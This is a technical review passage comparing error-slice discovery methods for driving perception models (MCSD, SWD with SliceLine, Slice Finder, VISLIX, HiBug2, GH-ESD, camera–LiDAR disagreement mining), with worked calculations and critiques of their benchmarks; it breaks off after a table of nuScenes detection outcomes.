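BDD100K already tags every image as daytime, night, or dawn or dusk, so anyone could have sorted the test results by time of day. It also tags six kinds of weather and six kinds of scene, and its bounding boxes are marked if the object is hidden or cut off. According to the dataset's supplement, *BDD100K* (2020), 52,511 images were taken by day, 39,986 at night and 7,285 at dawn or dusk.

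Yu, Chen and colleagues had compared detection on daytime and other images in 2018 with an older detector. Trained on a random mix of images, it reached an AP of 55.0% on daytime images and 50.9% on the rest, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A version trained only on non-daytime images scored slightly lower on such images, at 49.9%, so a shortage of night training data can't fully explain the gap. MCSD therefore confirmed a known weakness of detectors on this dataset without using the time-of-day tag. This has some value as a test of the method, much like recovering a planted slice, but it doesn't show that MCSD can find a weakness nobody had labelled.

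The slice is also far narrower than its description. Under Yu and colleagues' rule for α, it can hold at most about 250 test images, while the test set should contain about 8,000 night images. The AP of 53.8% covers only the images in the slice, and the paper gives no AP for night as a whole. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLOv7, trained on day and night images from BDD100K, reached an AP of 59.7% by day and 56.5% at night, averaged over all classes. Across the paper's seven detectors trained on both, the gap ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points. Darkness may lower AP more for pedestrians than for the average class, but 3 points is far less than 17.6. The detector probably does reasonably well on most night scenes and fails on a particular kind that the word "night" doesn't identify.

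AP also does not show how many pedestrians a car would miss at its chosen confidence threshold. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) artificially degraded photographs and found that the best threshold for a person detector fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. If darkness lowers confidence similarly, a detector that keeps its daytime threshold at night could miss more pedestrians than the drop in AP suggests.

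Measures that reward tight groups encourage narrow slices like these. *CB-SLICE* scores a slice by how uniformly its members belong to one known failure. It acknowledges that this may favour several small slices over a few large ones, but argues that small slices can expose separate failures within a broad one. This is sensible for repairing a detector, but deciding where a car may drive also requires knowing how much night driving the weakness affects.

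*Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset* (Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues, 2023) provides 11 further attributes for about 80,000 of the images, including illumination, reflections, precipitation and whether the windshield is clear. Comparing the slice with the remaining night images on these attributes might show whether the difficult scenes are unlit streets, wet roads or dirty windshields. If none of the attributes separated the two groups, MCSD might have found something the labels don't cover.

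Some labelled conditions are too rare for MCSD to isolate with these settings. Only 181 of the roughly 100,000 images in BDD100K (0.2%) show fog, while each slice holds at least 1% of the data. Even if the detector missed every pedestrian in fog, at least four out of five images in a slice would not show fog.

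## Rule search over machine-labelled attributes of pedestrians

BDD100K's tags for weather and time of day apply to whole images, so they can't distinguish two pedestrians in the same frame. The Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD), which Gannamaneni and colleagues developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tags each pedestrian separately and then searches for combinations of tags with high miss rates. People choose the possible tags in advance, and the search finds the weak combinations.

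### From cropped pedestrians to a table

Gannamaneni and colleagues based the driving vocabulary on published ontologies of road users (structured lists of the ways pedestrians can differ). They chose gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion and size. Size is split into ten bins of bounding-box area with equal numbers of pedestrians, and the other attributes have two values each. They treat this list as a description of the operational design domain, but it covers only pedestrians and the quality of their images, not weather, lighting or road type.

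SWD cuts every labelled pedestrian out of the image and pads the crop to a square, because CLIP would otherwise distort its proportions. For each property except occlusion and size, CLIP then picks the value whose description best fits the crop. Occlusion comes from BDD100K's human labels, and size comes from the bounding box. Gannamaneni (2023) had already studied CLIP for this kind of labelling, with a focus on pedestrians, in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*.

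SWD also records whether the tested model missed each pedestrian, based on how much the model's output overlaps the true box or outline. This gives a table with one row per pedestrian, such as "male, adult, dark clothing, occluded, missed". SWD can then search this table without the images, using algorithms designed for ordinary tables.

### Searching the combinations

SWD uses the *SliceLine* algorithm (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021), which was developed to find weak groups in tables. The possible rules form a lattice in which every rule sits below the broader rules it refines. The whole dataset is at the top, single conditions such as "occluded" are on the first level, and pairs are on the second, so "occluded and male" sits below both "occluded" and "male". Unlike the branches of a decision tree, these groups can overlap. The vocabulary for BDD100K gives 22 single conditions and 180 pairs.

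SliceLine scores each slice S by its error rate and its size:

score(S) = α · (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall error rate, n is the number of rows and |S| is the number of rows in the slice. The weight α, which is unrelated to the size limit α in MCSD, sets the importance of a high error rate relative to a large size. The whole dataset always scores 0. SliceLine returns only slices that have a positive score and at least a minimum size, by default 1% of the rows.

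In the running example of 10,000 pedestrians with 600 misses, the 800 half-hidden pedestrians in the dark have five times the overall miss rate and make up one in every 12.5 pedestrians. With α at 0.95, the value SWD uses, they score 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 11.5, or 3.2. The 2,000 pedestrians at night have a miss rate of 14.3% and score 1.1. A group of only 100 pedestrians with a miss rate of 60% would score 3.6 and rank above both.

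Under the scoring formula, no slice can score above 0 if α is 0.5 or less, because a slice can't contain more than all of the errors. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as the default in their algorithm but ran most of their experiments at 0.95. At 0.95, a slice with 1% of the pedestrians must contain more than 6.2% of the misses to get a positive score, and a slice with 20% of the pedestrians must contain more than 24.2%.

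SliceLine can find the highest-scoring slices without checking every rule. Adding a condition to a rule can raise the slice's error rate, but it can't increase the number of rows or errors. Suppose 120 pedestrians carry a label and the detector missed 5 of them. If adding conditions still leaves the minimum of 100 pedestrians, the miss rate is at most 5%, which is below the overall 6%. None of these narrower rules can have a positive score, so the search skips them all. It also skips a rule if the best score its refinements could reach is no higher than the lowest score on the current list of top slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on a table with 192 million rows and 75.6 million possible conditions. Only 209 conditions met the minimum size, and a search through six levels took about 42 minutes on a computing cluster.

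SWD doesn't need this pruning because its vocabulary is small. Combining all seven properties would produce only about 8,000 rules for BDD100K. Gannamaneni and colleagues combined at most two properties, so their results can't include a slice such as "occluded men in dark clothing".

### Why the older Slice Finder stops earlier

SliceLine is a response to Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed for the same kind of table. Slice Finder doesn't combine error and size into a score. It compares each slice with the rest of the data using an effect size, the difference between their average errors relative to the spread of the individual errors:

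effect size = √2 · (e_S − e_rest) / √(variance in S + variance in the rest)

A slice counts as problematic if its effect size reaches a threshold set by the user and the difference is statistically significant under Welch's t-test. Slice Finder lists rules with fewer conditions first and, among rules with the same number of conditions, larger slices first. It searches the lattice level by level and doesn't refine a slice once it is found to be problematic. Chung and colleagues reason that a refinement would be smaller and harder to read.

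Suppose the running example also has 1,200 half-hidden pedestrians in daylight, whom the detector finds as reliably as most others. "Night" and "half hidden" then each cover 2,000 pedestrians with 287 misses, and each has an effect size of 0.37. Their combination has an effect size of 0.74 and a miss rate of 30%. If the threshold is 0.3, Slice Finder returns the two broad conditions and never examines the combination. If the threshold is 0.4, it rejects the broad conditions, continues searching and returns the combination. SliceLine would give all three a positive score and rank the combination first.

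Sagadeeva and Boehm criticise this stopping rule because it may hide the slices with the largest errors. The objection is serious for driving, since reporting "night" as the slice would include 1,200 pedestrians whom the detector handles normally. However, Slice Finder offers better protection against chance findings because it limits how many of its discoveries are likely to be false, while SliceLine relies on a minimum slice size and on people inspecting the results.

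Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data into groups with more and fewer errors. These groups never overlap, so if the first split is between day and night, half-hidden pedestrians are divided between the two, and a weakness that spans both is easy to miss.

### Correcting for CLIP's mistakes

Both algorithms treat the table as correct, but in SWD, CLIP assigns some of the entries incorrectly. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore checked 60 crops by hand for each CLIP label in each dataset to estimate the label's precision, the share of crops with that label that really have the property. For BDD100K, precision was 0.69 for "young" and 0.95 for "adult".

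Mislabelled crops blur the difference between two groups. Let p be the precision of "young" and q the precision of "adult", and let a and b be the detector's true miss rates for young people and adults. The crops labelled young are a mixture of young people and adults, and so are the crops labelled adult. Their observed miss rates are:

e_young = p · a + (1 − p) · b

e_adult = (1 − q) · a + q · b

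Multiplying the first equation by q and the second by 1 − p, and then subtracting, eliminates b:

a = (q · e_young − (1 − p) · e_adult) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose the detector missed 12% of the crops labelled young and 5% of those labelled adult. These rates are invented, but the precisions come from the paper. The corrected miss rate for young people is (0.95 × 0.12 − 0.31 × 0.05) / 0.64, or 15.4%, and the corrected rate for adults is 4.5%.

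Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the true gap between the groups is the observed gap divided by p + q − 1. For age, the observed 7 points become 7 / 0.64, or about 11. If CLIP's labels were perfect, the denominator would be 1 and the gap would not change. The formula would be undefined if the labels carried no information, because the denominator would be 0.

Blur comes close to the second case. On BDD100K, the precision was 0.71 for "blurry" and 0.48 for "not blurry", so more than half of the crops that CLIP labelled sharp were blurry. The denominator is 0.19, and with the same observed rates of 12% for "blurry" and 5% for "not blurry", the corrected miss rate is about 23% for blurry pedestrians and −14% for sharp ones. A miss rate can't be negative, so at least one of these inputs must be wrong.

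The hand checks also add sampling error. With 60 samples, a precision near 0.5 has a standard error of about 6 points. If both blur precisions were 6 points higher, the corrected rate would be 17% instead of 23%, and if both were 6 points lower, it would be 47%. Similar changes to the age precisions move the corrected rate only between about 14% and 17%.

The derivation also uses the same a for young people whom CLIP labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. This assumes independence, meaning that within a true group, the detector's misses do not depend on whether CLIP was right. The assumption may well fail, because a pedestrian in poor light is hard for both networks. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 crops young and 4,000 adult, with the precisions above. The detector misses 10% of the young people and 5% of the adults whom CLIP labelled correctly, but 30% of everyone whom CLIP mislabelled.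 The observed miss rate for "young" is then 16.2% and the true rate for young people is 14.5%, but the formula gives 21%, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments sometimes violate the assumption. Their full equation has two more terms that account for violations, but people would have to measure these terms for every property and combination. SWD uses only the part derived above. For pairs of properties, it multiplies the correction factors of the single properties, so the denominators multiply as well. For age and blur on BDD100K, the combined denominator is about 0.12.

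The hand-checked precisions give these denominators for all properties that CLIP labelled:

| Property | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Age | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Skin colour | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Clothing colour | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Blur | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Construction worker | – | – | 0.62 |

SWD discards a slice as invalid if its denominator is close to zero. It runs SliceLine once on the observed errors and once on the corrected errors, then merges the two lists of slices.

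### Testing the correction where the truth is known

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested SWD on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no properties, in which they planted weak groups and then corrupted the labels. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. When label precision was above 80%, the search found nearly the same slices with and without the correction. With worse labels, the merged list recovered many more of the weak slices than the uncorrected search, but it also included a few false ones. The labels were corrupted at random, regardless of the planted errors, so the independence assumption held by design.

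A test on real photographs is more informative. CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities with human labels for 40 attributes, so the true error rate of any slice is available. (The paper also compares SWD with Domino and Spotlight on these pictures.) The tested model was an image classifier that had to recognise a person, and it was right 94.4% of the time. Many of the remaining pictures showed people in hats, where the classifier's answer was often "artifact". All seven of SWD's top slices contain "wearing a hat":

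| Hat and … | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed error was below the true error in every row. The correction reduced the average gap from 16 to 10 points but overshot in six of the seven rows. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider an overestimate the safer mistake. That is reasonable if someone will check the slice anyway, but an overestimate also moves the slice up the ranking, possibly ahead of a more serious weakness.

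The check for invalid slices worked in this test. On the uncorrected errors, the top slice was "wearing a hat" with "pale skin", a property that CLIP can barely recognise. SWD dropped it because its denominator was too small.

### Results on three perception models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then tested a detector and two segmentation models, which mark a pedestrian's pixels instead of drawing a box. The detector was Faster R-CNN, an established model, in a version trained on BDD100K. The segmentation models were SETR, trained on the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, and Panoptic-FCN, which an industrial partner had trained for railways, partly on the public railway dataset RailSem19. The error rates below are corrected, except for the overall rates, which follow from the paper's figures.

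| Model and dataset | Overall error | Worst of the top five slices | Largest of the top five slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | not blurry, occluded: 22.1% (14.2% of pedestrians) | not blurry: 12.6% (34.4%) |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin: 10.5% (9.2%) | dark skin: 5.9% (13.3%) |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | young, dark skin: 100% (8.1%) | young: 86.6% (25.5%) |

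Gannamaneni and colleagues used only the validation set of 10,000 images for BDD100K, but combined training and validation images for the two smaller datasets. Both models had trained on data from these collections, so they probably make more errors on unfamiliar images, and those errors may follow a different pattern.

The top five slices for Faster R-CNN are "not blurry" alone and "not blurry" combined with each of occluded, dark clothing, adult and male. It is odd for a detector to do worst on sharp pictures, and "not blurry" is also the least reliable of CLIP's labels on BDD100K. The published figures imply that the detector missed roughly 7% of the crops that CLIP labelled sharp and 5% of those it labelled blurry. The correction widened this difference to 12.6% against about 2%. SWD only accepts slices with at least 1.5 times the overall error, a threshold of 8.6% here, so "not blurry"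 passed because of the correction. Occlusion, the one property in this experiment that people had labelled, is not among the top five on its own.

All five slices for SETR contain "dark skin", and four combine it with "adult", "dark clothing", "female" or "not blurry". Only 55% of the crops labelled "dark skin" showed a person with dark skin. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe Cityscapes as fairly grey in tone, so CLIP may have given the label partly to people in shadow, who could also be harder to segment. A real weakness on people with dark skin would be serious, but this result isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

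The Cityscapes figures also contradict each other. The slice "dark skin" has 997 pedestrians and a corrected error of 5.9%, or about 59 misses. "Adult, dark skin" has 690 pedestrians and a corrected error of 10.5%, or about 72 misses, although it is a subset of the first slice. This is probably because SWD corrects single properties and pairs separately, without forcing the results to agree. The corrected rates are therefore only rough indications of where to look.

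The worst RailSem19 slice, "young, dark skin", shows a clearer problem. The paper reports how much each slice's error exceeds the overall error. Subtracting this excess from the slice's error gives an overall error of 64.4% for four of the top five slices, but 54.0% for "young, dark skin". If the true overall error is 64.4%, the corrected error for this slice must have been about 110% before it was capped at 100%. The denominators for age and skin colour on RailSem19, 0.39 and 0.45, multiply to 0.18, small enough to produce such a value. The label "young" was also wrong for more than half of the crops that had it.

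The model's overall error was 64%, so the usual cut-off would have required a slice to have an error of 97%. Gannamaneni and colleagues lowered the cut-off for this model to the overall error, so any slice worse than average could qualify. A railway operator would learn more from the overall error than from any of the slices.

Better labels would remove most of these problems. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest having people correct some of the labels, training CLIP further, or taking attributes from other sources such as depth sensors. For an experiment of this size, people could do all the labelling. Judging by the slice sizes, the BDD100K table had only about 2,240 pedestrians, which one person could label in around 12 hours at 20 seconds per crop. SWD's machine labels are more useful for collections with hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, where the 60 checks per value would take no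 more work than they did here.

### Pedestrians and errors outside the search

The table for BDD100K is short partly because Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians with a small pixel area before the search. They give three reasons. First, neither CLIP nor a person can reliably recognise age or gender in a tiny crop. Second, small pedestrians are usually far away and thus less urgent. Third, size is so closely linked to misses that it would dominate the results and hide less obvious weaknesses.

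The first reason is sound for the properties that CLIP labels. Whether the second holds depends on speed, because a car at 100 km/h needs more than 80 metres to stop, and a pedestrian at that distance covers few pixels. The third makes sense for researchers looking for something new, but an engineer deciding how fast a vehicle may drive needs to know how the miss rate depends on distance, and would have to measure that relationship separately.

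Gannamaneni and colleagues also limit SWD to missed pedestrians, because a vocabulary for false detections would have to cover nearly everything else in a street, including parts of objects.

SWD's search could not return "night", which Yu and colleagues had found in BDD100K, because it was not in SWD's vocabulary, although the dataset has a time-of-day tag for every image. Gannamaneni and colleagues connect the weaknesses involving dark colours to the many night scenes in the data. "Dark clothing" may therefore partly stand in for darkness, as a dim crop probably makes CLIP more likely to choose that label. Adding the time-of-day tag as an eighth property would have let the search compare dark clothing with night directly, and unlike CLIP's labels, this tag would have needed no correction.

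## Slices of single missed or false detections: VISLIX and GH-ESD

Rule search over pedestrian attributes does not cover false detections or anything outside its vocabulary. VISLIX and GH-ESD avoid both limits by treating each missed object and each false box as a separate item, grouping these items by the image content around them, and describing the groups in ordinary language.

### What a whole-image label does to a single miss

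Whole-image labels make crowded streets look like error slices, because one missed cyclist marks the entire scene as wrong, including the cars and pedestrians the detector found.

The label also makes the weakness harder to see. Suppose a detector misses 40% of cyclists half hidden by a van and 6% of all other objects, and each image has 15 other objects. Then 60% of images without such a cyclist contain at least one miss, compared with 76% of images with one. The detector misses these cyclists almost seven times as often as other objects, but the error rate for images that contain one is only about a quarter higher.

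Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD at Apple, measured this effect for one condition, "faces partially hidden by objects". When GH-ESD scored single faces, 8 of the 10 best matches belonged to the intended slice, compared with 6 of 10 when it scored whole images. A difference of two faces is weak evidence for the effect.

### VISLIX: clustering errors with their surroundings

VISLIX, from researchers at Bosch and two American universities, starts with a detector's correct detections, false boxes and missed objects. For each one, it cuts out the box and a window twice that size. It takes three slightly different crops of each region, embeds them with BLIP-2 (a model that links images and text) and averages the results. It then joins the box's embedding to the window's to form one vector.

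*VISLIX* gives the example of a car detector that put a box around three barrels. The box contains only the barrels, which look nothing like a car. The larger window shows that they are in the sidecar of a motorcycle, which probably caused the mistake.

The UMAP algorithm then compresses each embedding to 10 numbers, keeping neighbours close together where possible. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups the false boxes and missed objects that lie in dense regions and leaves out isolated errors. Unlike Domino, this method doesn't require users to choose the number of clusters.

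Clustering only the errors doesn't show where the error rate is high. A detector may make most of its car errors on busy streets simply because most cars are there. VISLIX therefore adds correct detections to each cluster and computes precision and recall. It averages the distance from each error to the nearest other error in the cluster, then adds every correct detection that is closer than this average to one of the errors.

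This rule makes tight clusters look worse. Several almost identical false boxes around one object shrink the average distance, which keeps correct detections out of the slice and lowers its precision.

The earlier snow query shows a related problem. It returned 5 false boxes and 8 missed cars, and VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that it added only three correct detections to these errors. These figures don't measure how well the detector works in snow, because the query searches written explanations, which VISLIX generates only for errors. For a group of people with horses, VISLIX reported a precision of 0.32, but counting all the people in those images gave 0.42. The precision for the whole validation set was 0.61.

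To describe a cluster, VISLIX prompts LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, for the contents of the box and the window, the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the view. GPT-3.5 can generate up to ten more questions before it writes a short explanation of the error. It then summarises the most typical explanations in the cluster.

### What six driving experts made of it

The developers didn't test VISLIX on driving data. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and trained a separate Fast R-CNN detector for each of four kinds of object. The validation images gave these results:

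| Detector | mAP | False boxes | Missed objects | Slices found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 86.7% | 165 | 64 | 7 |
| Car | 75.6% | 186 | 209 | 13 |
| Chair | 47.8% | 481 | 530 | 15 |
| Person | 75.4% | 2,066 | 808 | 24 |

The car slices included vehicles at airports, buses mistaken for cars, cars overlapping in the street, and exhibition cars with open hoods. The bus and overlapping-car slices would be useful to a driving team, but the mix of slices mostly reflects what people photograph.

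The evaluation's link to driving is its six experts, who had all worked on driver assistance or automated driving, for an average of 6.7 years. Each explored two of the detectors for thirty minutes and rated the explanations for the other two. They agreed that an explanation was correct in 65% of cases, were neutral in 21% and disagreed in 14%. These ratings show that the experts found most of the explanations plausible, but not that the detector would fail on new pictures that fit them.

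Some explanations were clearly wrong. One attributed an error to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more likely found only part of the dog. Another attributed errors to objects that resemble chairs, although the real difficulty was that the detections were tiny. The developers tried adding the size of the detection to the language model's instructions, but this had little effect. A distant pedestrian is also a tiny detection. If the box is 40 pixels wide, the larger window is only 80 pixels wide, too narrow to show much of the road or the weather. The developers acknowledge that a window twice the width of the box may give too little context for small objects.

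The experts also noticed errors in the labels. Some of the "false" cars were real cars that nobody had labeled, so a cluster can come from a flaw in the test set instead of the detector.

In a repair experiment, the developers trained the person detector for one more round on training images that resembled eight of its slices. Its mAP rose from 75.4% to 78.8% when they selected the images by embedding and to 78.5% when they used the written descriptions. Another round on the original training data lowered it to 72.7%. The developers seem to have measured the gain on the same validation images they used to find the slices, so the improvement on new photographs may be smaller.

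### HiBug2: tags first, then slices

HiBug2, also called DebugAgent, is closer to rule search, but a language model generates the vocabulary. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the method as a successor to HiBug, which generated tags for the data and grouped images by one attribute at a time. HiBug's tags often overlapped. For example, its tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12".

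HiBug2 prompts GPT to describe how pairs of images differ and to name properties that would make the task difficult. The answers cover the object, its background and the whole image, for example "background clutter: high". GPT then fixes a list of values for each attribute and labels the dataset. HiBug2 searches combinations of these tags, skips any with fewer than 10 members, and reports those on which the model scores at least 0.2 below its overall average. For detectors, the score is the average overlap (IoU) with the true boxes.

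Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians in 2,481 images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded by day in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. With three tags per slice, they found 4,808 error slices for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the detector with the fewest. That is too many to review, and the slices overlap heavily because an object can belong to many combinations of tags.

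The four detectors had largely the same worst slices. On average, they shared 86% of the worst tenth of their slices, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that some scenes are inherently difficult for detection. Another possible reason is that three of the four detectors were trained on the same COCO images.

HiBug2's repair test is more relevant to driving than VISLIX's. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector, RTMDet-X, on 500 additional KITTI images chosen from its worst slices. Its mAP rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 after fine-tuning on 500 random images and 0.673 on images chosen with HiBug.

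### GH-ESD: from proposed condition to score

Tags joined by "and" can describe an image as containing a person and a partly hidden bicycle, but not that the person is blocking the view of the bicycle. GH-ESD therefore tests whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "dumpster that looks like a truck".

The phrases come from two sources. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) uses general knowledge and a short description of the task to list conditions likely to cause errors. A vision-language model also captions regions in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring properties in these captions into more phrases. On Apple's benchmark, most of the benefit came from the general-knowledge phrases, which reached a precision at 10 of 0.62 on their own, compared with 0.21 for the caption-based phrases and 0.73 for both together.

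To score an object, GH-ESD gives the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL the image, the coordinates of the object's box and the phrase, and asks for "yes" or "no". Before answering, the model assigns a raw number z, called a logit, to every possible next word. GH-ESD uses only two of them:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5, the score c is 0.82. Equal logits give 0.5. Asking the model for a number directly, or allowing "not sure" as a third answer, worked much worse in a test by Zhang and colleagues.

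### The slope test

To check whether errors become more frequent as the score rises, GH-ESD drops all objects with a score of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest, and moves a window along the list, skipping windows with fewer than about five objects. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors ℓ (1 for an error, 0 for a correct detection) as a function of the scores:

slope = Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)²

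Here c̄ and ℓ̄ are the averages in the window. GH-ESD takes the largest slope over all the windows and keeps the condition if that slope exceeds 0.2. A constant slope of 0.2 over the whole range from 0.5 to 1 would raise the error rate by 10 percentage points.

The same threshold means very little in a narrow window, because a single miss can produce a steep slope. For example, if five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector missed only the last one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold.

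This would happen often with windows of five. Whenever four correctly detected objects come just before a missed one in the sorted list, the slope of that window is above 0.2, however the scores are spaced. If 100 objects match a condition and the detector misses 6% of them regardless of the score, this pattern appears in the list more than 99% of the time, so GH-ESD would keep almost any condition with that many matches.

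In practice, the windows must often be wider. For the partly hidden faces, Zhang and colleagues report a largest slope of 1.32, which is too low for windows of five closely spaced scores. If one window covers the whole range and the error rate is 6% at every score, a condition with 1,000 evenly spread matches would almost never pass by chance. A condition with 100 matches would pass about 11% of the time, and one with 30 about a quarter of the time. Taking the largest of several slopes raises these figures. Chance findings are therefore mainly a risk for rare conditions, which are also the ones an engineer is least likely to have thought of.

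The slope can also be near zero for a condition with a high miss rate and large for one with an ordinary miss rate. Suppose Qwen gives all 800 half-hidden pedestrians in the dark from the earlier example a score near 0.95, and the detector misses 30% of them at every score. The slope is then about zero, apart from chance variation, although this is a severe error slice. A condition whose miss rate rises from 1% at a score of 0.5 to 12% at a score of 1 has a slope of 0.22 and passes, even though its average miss rate is about 6.5%, close to the detector's overall 6%.

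Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds on the error rate are difficult to choose and that a high rate may come from bad grouping. In their comparison, the slope test had a 3.7% higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than an error-rate threshold, and it was less sensitive to the threshold chosen. A stricter test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance, changed the F1 score only from 0.77 to 0.78, and the result held up after a correction for testing many conditions. However, the benchmark does not contain ordinary errors, so these findings may not apply to them.

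### GESD and its overwritten errors

Zhang and colleagues built and published the benchmark, GESD (Grounded Error Slice Dataset). It contains 12,116 images: 5,000 from COCO, 3,769 from KITTI and 3,347 from a collection of face photographs. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model on these images and pooled the false and missed detections. Three computer vision researchers studied these errors and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices and correcting boxes and outlines.

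Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices. The slices are then the only weaknesses left, so a method can't be marked wrong for finding a real weakness that the researchers had not defined. The replacement also removes the scattered errors that produce chance findings. A condition unrelated to any of the slices now has no errors, so its slope is zero and GH-ESD correctly rejects it. On a real test set, the same condition would have some ordinary misses, and GH-ESD might accept it.

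This effect may explain why GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" for lack of a consistent trend in the errors, although detectors usually miss distant objects far more often than near ones. Distance is not among the 21 detection slices, so the overwriting would have turned many misses of distant cars into correct detections.

The scores are precision at 5, 10 and 20 for the closest slice that a method found, averaged over the 21 detection slices:

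| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 (with GPT) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 (with Gemini) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug, adapted to objects | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FACTS, with whole-image labels | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

FACTS is a clustering method for classifiers, and its low score fits the argument against whole-image labels. GH-ESD leads HiBug2 by 10 points at ten matches but by only one point at five when both use Gemini. With 21 slices, a 10-point lead is about 21 more correct matches out of 210.

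GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. The descriptions of 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched one of the defined slices, compared with 36% for HiBug2. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also proposed GH-ESD's phrases, so the judgements may have been biased towards its own wording.

Zhang and colleagues don't report results for KITTI separately. Eight of the 21 detection slices concern things found on a road, and GH-ESD's average precision at 10 on these is 0.73, the same as overall:

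| Slice defined by the researchers | Closest slice found by GH-ESD | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Red traffic sign detected as stop sign | red octagonal object near stop sign | 1.0 |
| Dumpster detected as truck | dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 1.0 |
| Person in a car missed | out of focus person | 0.9 |
| Partially obscured car missed | cars that are more than 30% obscured | 0.8 |
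| Ridden or pushed bicycle, seen from front or back | bicycle partially occluded by a person | 0.8 |
| Trailer detected as truck | trailers that look like a truck | 0.7 |
| Car with open doors detected as truck | freight cars that look like a truck | 0.4 |
| Stroller detected as bicycle | folding bicycle | 0.2 |

A slice can score well on precision at 10 if it contains the right objects, even if its description is wrong. Nine of the ten best matches for "out of focus person" were people sitting in cars, but an engineer who read that phrase would look for a problem with the camera's focus. None of the eight slices describes weather, darkness or a type of road. The slices are useful for choosing new training images but not for route planning, because a vehicle can't plan a route that avoids objects such as dumpsters.

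For conditions that describe false detections, the slope also can't show how often the errors occur. GH-ESD scores correct detections, missed objects and false boxes, but not dumpsters that the detector rightly ignores. Almost every item that strongly matches "dumpster that looks like a truck" is therefore an error by construction, however rarely the detector mistakes a dumpster for a truck.

### Repairing the bicycle detector

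Zhang and colleagues also used the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to improve a Faster R-CNN detector. As a baseline, they fine-tuned it on all COCO training images with bicycles, which raised its mAP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. They then fine-tuned it with GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with a high loss, which raised the mAP to 33.6. They defined the groups by object class and by whether the image probably contained such a bicycle.

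The gain is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the slice. The GroupDRO run used five times the baseline's learning rate, and its group weights started out equal and hardly moved. With a step size of 0.00001 and about 2,000 training steps, a group whose loss stays near 1 gains only about 2% in weight. Most of the effect must come from weighting the groups equally from the start, which gives bicycles more influence than weighting every object equally. A run with groups based only on object class, at the same learning rate, would show what the discovered slice added. Zhang and colleagues also report the result for all bicycles, not for the partly hidden ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model improved on the slice itself.

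## Mining rules from camera and LiDAR disagreement

Cao and colleagues also search for combinations of attributes, as SWD does, but they compare two detectors, one for the camera and one for LiDAR. LiDAR can make up for the camera when it finds a pedestrian the camera misses, but combining the two sensors is unlikely to help when both miss the pedestrian.

### Four outcomes for every object

Cao and colleagues ran the camera-only detector StreamPETR and the LiDAR-only detector TransFusion-L over the same scenes. An object counts as found if a detector draws a box around it with a confidence of at least 0.3 and, seen from above, the box and the true box have an IoU above 0.3. This gives every object one of four labels: both, camera only, LiDAR only or neither. The database holds about 0.4 million objects: 187,544 from the nuScenes validation set, about 191,000 from the Waymo Open Dataset and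 about 19,000 from KITTI. The main rates come from nuScenes:

| Objects | Neither | LiDAR only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 37.8% |
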